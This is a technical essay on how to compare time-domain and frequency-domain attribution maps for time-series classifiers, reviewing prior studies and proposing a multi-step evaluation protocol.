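In *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested attributions over time points on simulated series. The longer journal version, *What about the Latent Space?*, covers ten experiments. In four of them, the class depends on a short shape that takes up a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. These features are latent, meaning that no single time point holds them. They explained six kinds of network with methods including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP.

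Schröder and colleagues report a "systematic failure" of time maps when the class depends on latent features. This is convincing evidence that the maps are hard to read, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The time map of the 1 Hz wave accounted exactly for the output, although nobody could have read the frequency from it. Schröder and colleagues suggest redesigning integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to score latent features, which is roughly what inspection layers do.

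Some of the networks had not learned the task, so there is no known answer to check their maps against. In the phase experiments, a standard recurrent network was right 52% of the time, close to chance for two classes. In the shape experiments, the plain convolutional network was right 62% of the time.

Attribution methods can also fail when their units match those of the task. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) used artificial series with known informative time steps and features, and reported results for networks with accuracy above 95%. Most combinations of network and attribution method still failed to identify importance over time. On one kind of dataset, the methods found the right time steps but not the informative features within them.

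To score a time map against a list of frequencies, one needs a rule for translating between them, and the rule can decide the result. Take the exact time map of the 1 Hz wave in the low channel:

- The DFT of the map has components at 0, 1 and 2 Hz, with relative amplitudes of 0.318, 0.5 and 0.318. Only 44% of the total is at the right frequency.
- Dividing the map by the signal before transforming it, as DFT-LRP does, puts 100% at the right frequency. But this produces the frequency map, so the score no longer belongs to the time map.
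- Translating the answer into time marks every point as relevant, because the wave fills the whole signal. Any map with only positive scores then has a λ of 1, even a random one.

Vielhaben and colleagues report no λ for time points. They show a time-domain map with relevance spread fairly evenly over the signal, and argue that the network's strategy can be understood only in the frequency domain.

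### Other routes to the right class

A network can also solve a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. In two of Schröder and colleagues' experiments, the dominant wave is three times as strong in one class as in the other. A network could often distinguish these classes by unusually high values at a few time points, without measuring any particular frequency.

A network that solves the task as intended can still use information that the official answer leaves out. In the 16-class task, to recognise a signal with target waves of 5 and 16 cycles, the network must also detect that the waves of 32 and 53 cycles are absent. The official answer lists only the waves that are present, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give absent waves a score of zero even if they were listed.

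One can check how a network reaches its answer by planting a feature in the training data and testing whether the network responds to it. Vielhaben and colleagues added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every spoken zero in AudioMNIST and trained a network on the modified dataset. The network classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zeros, regardless of the digit spoken, so it was using the noise.

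In LRP's frequency map, the relevance fell between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was strongest. In the time map, the stretches before and after the spoken word became relevant, which showed that something outside the word mattered but not what it was.

### A dataset with both kinds of answer

A dataset with some classes defined in time and others in frequency would avoid the need to translate explanations between time and frequency. One network would learn all the classes, some defined by a short event at a known but varying position and others by a wave that fills the signal. The test would score time maps only on the event classes and frequency maps only on the wave classes. Vielhaben and colleagues expected that time points might be more informative than frequencies for signals with time-localised features.

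To check that the model relies on the event or wave, one could regenerate each test signal without it and confirm that the predicted class changes. The new signals would stay on the data manifold if the training data included signals with neither feature.

The scores would still have to be compared with different chance levels. If the event covers 10 of 200 time points, a map of random positive scores has a λ of about 0.05. If the wave is one of 101 frequencies, the random λ is about 0.01. The test would show how reliably a method finds an event over time points and a wave over frequencies in the same network. It would not show which map is more faithful for a given signal, because it never scores both maps on the same class.

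No published study appears to have run this test. Schröder and colleagues used both kinds of class, but in separate experiments and with maps over time points only. Rezaei, Halev and Liu came closer by including both short shapes and dominant frequencies in the artificial signals for their uncertainty-principle test. But that test checks whether two maps can show the same feature, not whether either map is right.

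## What a fair comparison has to control for

Localisation tests do not alter the signal, but they never score a time map and a frequency map of the same input by the same criterion. A flipping test can, if its two sets of altered signals are comparable. No single control ensures this, because the scores can differ for unrelated reasons. One unit may account for more of the output than the other, removing it may distort the signal more, or its attribution may be better.

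### Measuring how far the signal has moved

The four published comparisons all measured removal by counting units. The share of the signal's energy removed is a more neutral horizontal axis. On that axis, the time and frequency curves of the 1 Hz wave coincide for the linear model.

The distance between the original and the altered signal is a more general measure than the energy removed. With the DFT and a zero replacement, the squared distance equals the energy removed, but with other removal rules the two differ. For example, replacing the point at a wave's crest with the average of its neighbours hardly changes the signal, so the distance is small even though a count of units includes that point as removed. Distance also works for overlapping time-frequency windows if one measures it after transforming back to time points.

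Matching the energy can still leave a real difference between units. Let *u* be a 1 Hz wave and *v* a 4 Hz wave, both starting at a crest and each scaled to an energy of 1. The signal is *x* = 3*u* + *v*, and the model's weights are *w* = *v*. The model's output is 1, all of it from the 4 Hz wave, which holds 10% of the signal's energy.

Over frequencies, removing that wave takes the output to zero at a cost of 10% of the energy. Time points can't do this, because every point mixes both waves. The exact time map gives point *n* the score *v*ₙ(3*u*ₙ + *v*ₙ). After removing the highest-scoring points with 10% of the energy, the output is still 0.75, and it reaches zero only at about 38%. Even the most economical choice of time points would need about 29%. (Some points contribute negatively, so the time curve then falls to about −0.8 before returning to zero, and anyone computing an area needs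 a rule for negative values.)

Both attributions in this example are exact, so the remaining gap measures separability, meaning how cleanly the units divide what the model uses from what it does not use. Separability depends on the units, the signal and the model together.

Two changes that move a signal equally far can disturb a nonlinear model by different amounts. For example, zeroing one crest of a 1 Hz wave of amplitude 1 moves the signal as far as shrinking the whole wave by a tenth, but only zeroing the crest activates the high channel of the two-filter network. An energy axis can also hide a wrong ranking, so it should be used alongside other controls.

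### Random order and best order

The easiest control is to remove units in random order, separately for each kind of unit. Brüsch and colleagues did this for frequencies in their FLEXtime study. The table gives the average probability of the true class when only 10% of the frequencies remain.

| Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
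| Heartbeats | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Spoken digits | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

FLEXtime scores nearly the same on the physical activity and heartbeat datasets, but it beats chance by 0.61 on the first and by only 0.06 on the second. Integrated gradients does worse than chance on heartbeats. The margin over chance could differ just as easily between two units as between two datasets, even when the scores are similar.

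In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared pixel methods with CartoonX, their method that learns a mask over wavelet coefficients. On 100 photographs, they kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the others with noise. With few units kept, CartoonX preserved the network's output better than the pixel methods did. They also ran random orders of both units, and they note that a random order of wavelet coefficients is not inherently more efficient than a random order of pixels.

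This rules out the possibility that any wavelet coefficients would have worked, but not that any *large* ones would have. Photographs concentrate their energy in a few wavelet coefficients, which is why image compression keeps the largest. Removing or keeping units in order of amplitude is therefore a useful second control.

Randomly chosen units are also scattered, while a map's top units are often neighbours, and Wang and Wang found that removing scattered units does extra damage. One could preserve the clustering by sliding the whole map along its axis by a random amount. This suits time maps better than frequency maps, because most signals are stronger at low frequencies, so a shifted frequency map would usually remove less energy.

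Random orders alone can't put two units on one scale. In the linear examples, random orders had the same AUC in every unit, but the exact maps did not. One also needs the best AUC that any ranking of those units could reach. For deletion, a normalised score is then

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{method}}}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{best}}}.$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. For the 1 Hz wave with *w* = *x*, the exact time and frequency maps both score 1, despite their very different raw AUCs. The frequency map that ranked 29 irrelevant frequencies first scores only 0.42, although its raw AUC was better than that of the exact time map.

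This normalisation is a proposal that follows from the linear case, and its weakness is that the best order is hard to find. An exact search has to run the model on every subset of units, about a million runs for 20 units and more than 10³⁰ for 101 frequencies. Kolek and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can efficiently compute the best mask for inputs of realistic size.

At each step, a greedy search removes the unit whose removal lowers the output most. It needs 5,151 runs for 101 frequencies and 20,100 for 200 time points, but about 32 million for a recording of 8,000 points. It can also do worse than a random order. In the earlier example with interchangeable units A and B, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a greedy search leaves both until last. Its AUC is 0.70, compared with 0.64 for a random order and 0.40 for the best one.

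Grouping the signal into about 20 segments and 20 frequency bands makes the exact search possible, but the comparison is then coarser. Without grouping, one can use the lowest AUC that any method or search has found. If none of them found the best order, *S* is too high, and the error may be larger in one unit than in the other.

The best order may also exploit artefacts, so a faithful map can score lower for not finding the removals that confuse the network fastest. *S* is unstable when the random and best AUCs are nearly equal, and for the wave's two one-second segments it is 0/0. The difference between these two AUCs should therefore be reported with *S*.

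### The same alterations for both maps

Another approach is to translate both rankings into one kind of unit and flip only those units, so that both curves come from the same kind of altered signal. The DFT-LRP formula converts a time map into a frequency map. Converting a frequency map into a time map needs an additional rule, because 101 frequency scores can't determine 200 time scores.

One reasonable rule takes the smallest weights that reproduce the frequency scores. Let *q*ₖₙ be the height of wave *k* at point *n*, counting each mirrored pair of coefficients as one wave, and let *E*ₖ be the wave's energy. The translated time score is

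$$R'_n=x_n\sum_{k:\,E_k>0}\frac{R_k}{E_k}\,q_{kn}.$$

The total stays the same if frequencies absent from the signal have scores of zero. FreqRISE gives absent frequencies a positive score, so the background would first have to be subtracted from its maps. Weights from a learned mask are not contributions, so this rule doesn't suit them.

The 1 Hz wave in the low channel shows why the direction of translation matters. The original time map gives 0.0057 to a crest and 0.0007 to a trough, because the network discards negative values. The frequency map, translated into time points, gives 0.0032 to both. In a deletion test over time points, half of its early removals would therefore be troughs, and it would score worse than the time map even though the frequency map was exact. Translating the time map into frequencies instead gives the same frequency map, so the two tie.

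A fair comparison has to test both maps twice, once by altering time points and once by altering frequencies. A map that does better in both tests probably captures better what the model depends on. If each map does better only in its own units, the result doesn't show that either is more faithful. Testing in both units is useful for maps that are estimated separately, such as those from RISE and FreqRISE. It is unnecessary for LRP and integrated gradients with a linear transform, because their time and frequency maps share one estimate of the model.

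As with localisation, the translation rule can decide the result, so researchers should fix it before they see any scores.

### Every method in every unit

A crossed design runs every method in every unit, so a comparison doesn't have to change the method and the unit at once, as Kechris and colleagues did in their comparison with TIMING. Vielhaben and colleagues used a crossed design, and so did Rezaei and Liu in a larger comparison.

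The spoken-digit results show why a fair comparison needs more than one explanation method. In the insertion test, integrated gradients favored frequencies over time points, while LRP favored time points. The average over these two methods and gradient × input favors frequencies, 0.59 to 0.46, but it describes none of the three well. A study with only one method would have found a clear winner, but that winner would have depended on the method chosen.

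Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) separate the two effects for images in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. Their method, ShearletX, learns a mask over the coefficients of shearlets, which are like wavelets but stretched and tilted to fit edges. They also built WaveletX, which has the same objective but uses ordinary wavelets. WaveletX differs from CartoonX only by a penalty on the brightness left in the masked picture.

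Going from CartoonX to WaveletX changes only the penalty, and going from WaveletX to ShearletX changes only the unit. In their examples, the penalty removed blurry patches and the shearlets made the edges crisper. Comparing CartoonX directly with ShearletX would have made both improvements appear to come from the shearlets.

A method should also get the same amount of tuning in every unit. Brüsch and colleagues chose FLEXtime's settings on 100 validation samples per data split, using the same top-10% test that they later used to measure its faithfulness. They searched over three settings for FLEXtime and one for FreqMask. Tuning on separate samples is legitimate, but a wider search is more likely to find a high score.

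Researchers sometimes change a method when they apply it to a new unit. Rezaei and Liu split series into components such as trend and season, and found that gradient-based methods gave all the components similar scores because the inverse transform simply adds them up. So they multiplied each component's scores by the drop in the model's confidence after removing that component. This fix is sensible, but it produces a hybrid of two attribution methods, so a table shouldn't list it as the same method in another unit.

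A crossed design is most informative if it includes some methods that use the same estimate of the model for both types of unit and some that make a separate estimate for each. Suppose frequencies beat time points by 0.10 for integrated gradients, which uses the same estimate, and by 0.15 for masking, which makes separate ones. The 0.10 gap can't come from a better estimate of the model, so it indicates how much the units and their removal contribute. Only the remaining 0.05 of the masking gap could come from a better estimate, and even that may reflect an interaction between masking and the units.

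### Removal rules and their artefacts

Wang and Wang point out that nobody has found a replacement value that theory justifies as uninformative. The realistic aim is therefore a result that holds under several imperfect replacement rules. A second rule can change the winner, as it did in one of the comparisons between TIMING and Fourier coefficients.

Kolek and colleagues replace the missing values with random noise that has the mean and spread of the image's own coefficients, which gave more meaningful CartoonX pictures than zeros did. They reject estimating the values because a network trained to fill gaps might always add a car next to a traffic light. If a mask then omits the car, one can't tell whether the classifier ignores cars or the network put the car back.

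Even this rule treats the two units differently. It uses one mean and one spread for all the pixels in a photograph, but a separate mean and spread for each wavelet scale, so the wavelet noise roughly keeps the photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail. Pixel noise is equally strong at every scale, unlike the detail in most photographs. Part of CartoonX's advantage could come from the gentler wavelet noise, although the random-order result suggests that this part is not large.

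Using several rules is more informative if one also measures the artefacts. Kolek and colleagues propose a hallucination score for ShearletX that measures edges present in an explanation but not in the original image. They also prove that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in a continuous image. An edge appears as coefficients that shrink slowly as the shearlets become finer, and multiplying coefficients by a bounded mask can't make them shrink more slowly.

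The theorem covers the masked picture shown to a person but not the noisy pictures given to the classifier during the search, which matter for a fidelity test. The score also counts only edges, so units whose removal leaves smooth ripples score better. For time series, a fairer check would measure both the energy that removal adds at frequencies where the original had almost none and the energy it adds at moments where the original was silent. Removing time points does badly on the first measure, and removing frequencies does badly on the second.

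A fair comparison also has to account for how sensitive the model is to changes in each domain. In Rezaei and Liu's noise test on AudioMNIST, noise in the frequencies disturbed their ResNet about 1.2 times as much as noise in the time points. For InceptionTime, the ratio was only about a third. A correction measured on one network therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for the same recordings.

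### Counting information instead of units

CartoonX belongs to a family of methods called rate-distortion explanations, after the theory of lossy compression. The rate is how much of the input one keeps, and the distortion is how much the model's output changes. In the notation used earlier, the task is to find the mask *m* of zeros and ones that solves

$$\min_{\|m\|_0\le\ell}\;\mathbb E_v\left[d\Big(f(x),\,f\big(T^{-1}(m\circ z+(1-m)\circ v)\big)\Big)\right],$$

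where ‖*m*‖₀ is the number of units kept, *ℓ* is the limit on that number, *v* is random noise and *d* measures the change in the output. In practice, Kolek and colleagues let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and add a penalty for its size.

A model with two inputs illustrates the effect of the units. If its output depends only on the direction of the input point from the origin and not on its distance, one polar coordinate, the angle, is enough to preserve the output. In *x* and *y* coordinates, neither coordinate is enough alone. Both descriptions contain two coordinates, so the difference can't come from the number of units.

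CartoonX still measures the rate by counting coefficients, so comparing it with pixel masks has the same problem as any count of units. For ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues therefore introduce a conciseness-preciseness score, which is high when an explanation keeps little information from the image and still preserves the classifier's decision. They report that ShearletX does better than earlier mask methods on this score and on the hallucination score, both of which they designed.

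The wave example shows what changes when we count information. Suppose we want to preserve 90% of the linear model's output and store every number in 8 bits. We also need log₂(*n* choose *k*) bits to record which *k* of the *n* units we kept.

| Signal | Time points kept | Bits | Frequencies kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz wave | 120 of 200 | about 1,150 | 1 of 101 | about 23 |
| Spike | 1 of 200 | about 16 | 90 of 101 | about 1,490 |

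Measuring description length in bits preserves the real difference in compactness and removes most of the effect of empty units. Adding 100 empty frequencies to the wave halves the AUC of its frequency map but adds only one bit to the description.

The result still depends on the code. The 120 values lie on a single cosine, so a code that stored the cosine instead would remove most of the disadvantage of the time map. With the best possible code, the number of bits depends only on the partial signal, however we divided it up. A simple code favors whichever units describe the signal with fewer values, so a comparison in bits has to state which code it uses.

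Rate-distortion tests also check only whether an explanation keeps enough of the input to preserve the output, so an explanation can score well even if it leaves out one of two redundant tones. A low rate supports the claim that an explanation is compact and sufficient, but a deletion test is needed to check whether it is complete.

### Whether people can use the units

None of these measurements shows which unit helps a person. Preferences are weak evidence too, because people may like a display that doesn't improve their decisions. Kolek and colleagues argue for CartoonX partly from examples. In one, a network had labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and they saw a man holding a baby in the CartoonX picture. A user test would measure whether other people see the same thing and whether seeing it helps them predict the network's next mistake.

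The heart-rate network of Kechris and colleagues offers a task with a right answer, because the true heart rates are known. In one recording, the network's error was 0.93 beats per minute, and the frequency map highlighted the heart rate and twice the heart rate. In another, the error was 26.78 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Participants could see many such recordings and decide which estimates to trust, and researchers could count the correct decisions.

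Such a test should control for the plot itself, because a frequency map usually comes with a plot of the spectrum, and the spectrum alone may reveal that the arm was moving. It should therefore show people either the time plot or the spectrum, with no scores, the real scores or scores in the wrong places. If people do as well with the bare spectrum as with the real scores on it, the attribution added nothing to the plot.

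The participants and the task also limit the conclusion. Sleep specialists recognize the N2 stage by bursts of 12 to 14 Hz activity or by K-complexes, which are brief waveforms. Brüsch and colleagues found that FLEXtime's average map for N2 had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. A frequency map suits the bursts, but it can't show when a K-complex occurred. A test with only bursts would favor frequency explanations, so a fair test should include both patterns.

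### A protocol

The controls support different claims, so a study can stop early if it needs only one of them.

1. **Cross the methods and units.** Run at least two attribution methods on the same model and inputs in every unit, with equal tuning. If the gap between units is similar for all the methods, one may attribute it to the units and their removal. If it changes with the method, one may report only results for particular combinations.
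2. **Add random and amplitude orders in each unit.** A map that beats both is better than chance and does more than pick out the strongest parts of the signal.
3. **Estimate the best order in each unit and report *S*.** A high value supports the claim that the map ranks its own units well. This comparison is fairer across units than raw AUCs, provided that the searches were equally thorough.
4. **Plot the output against the distance moved.** If the output falls sooner in one unit, a smaller change to the signal is enough there. The claim concerns separability.
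5. **Translate the rankings and flip in both units.** Only a map that wins in both directions supports the claim that it is more faithful than a map in other units. Skip this step if the maps share their coefficients.
6. **Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other removal rules, and measure the artefacts in each unit.** A result that survives doesn't depend on one particular replacement.
7. **Measure how much information preserves the output.** With a stated code, fewer bits support the claim that one explanation is more compact.
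8. **Give people a task with known answers.** Better decisions than with the bare plot support the claim that a unit helps those people with that task.
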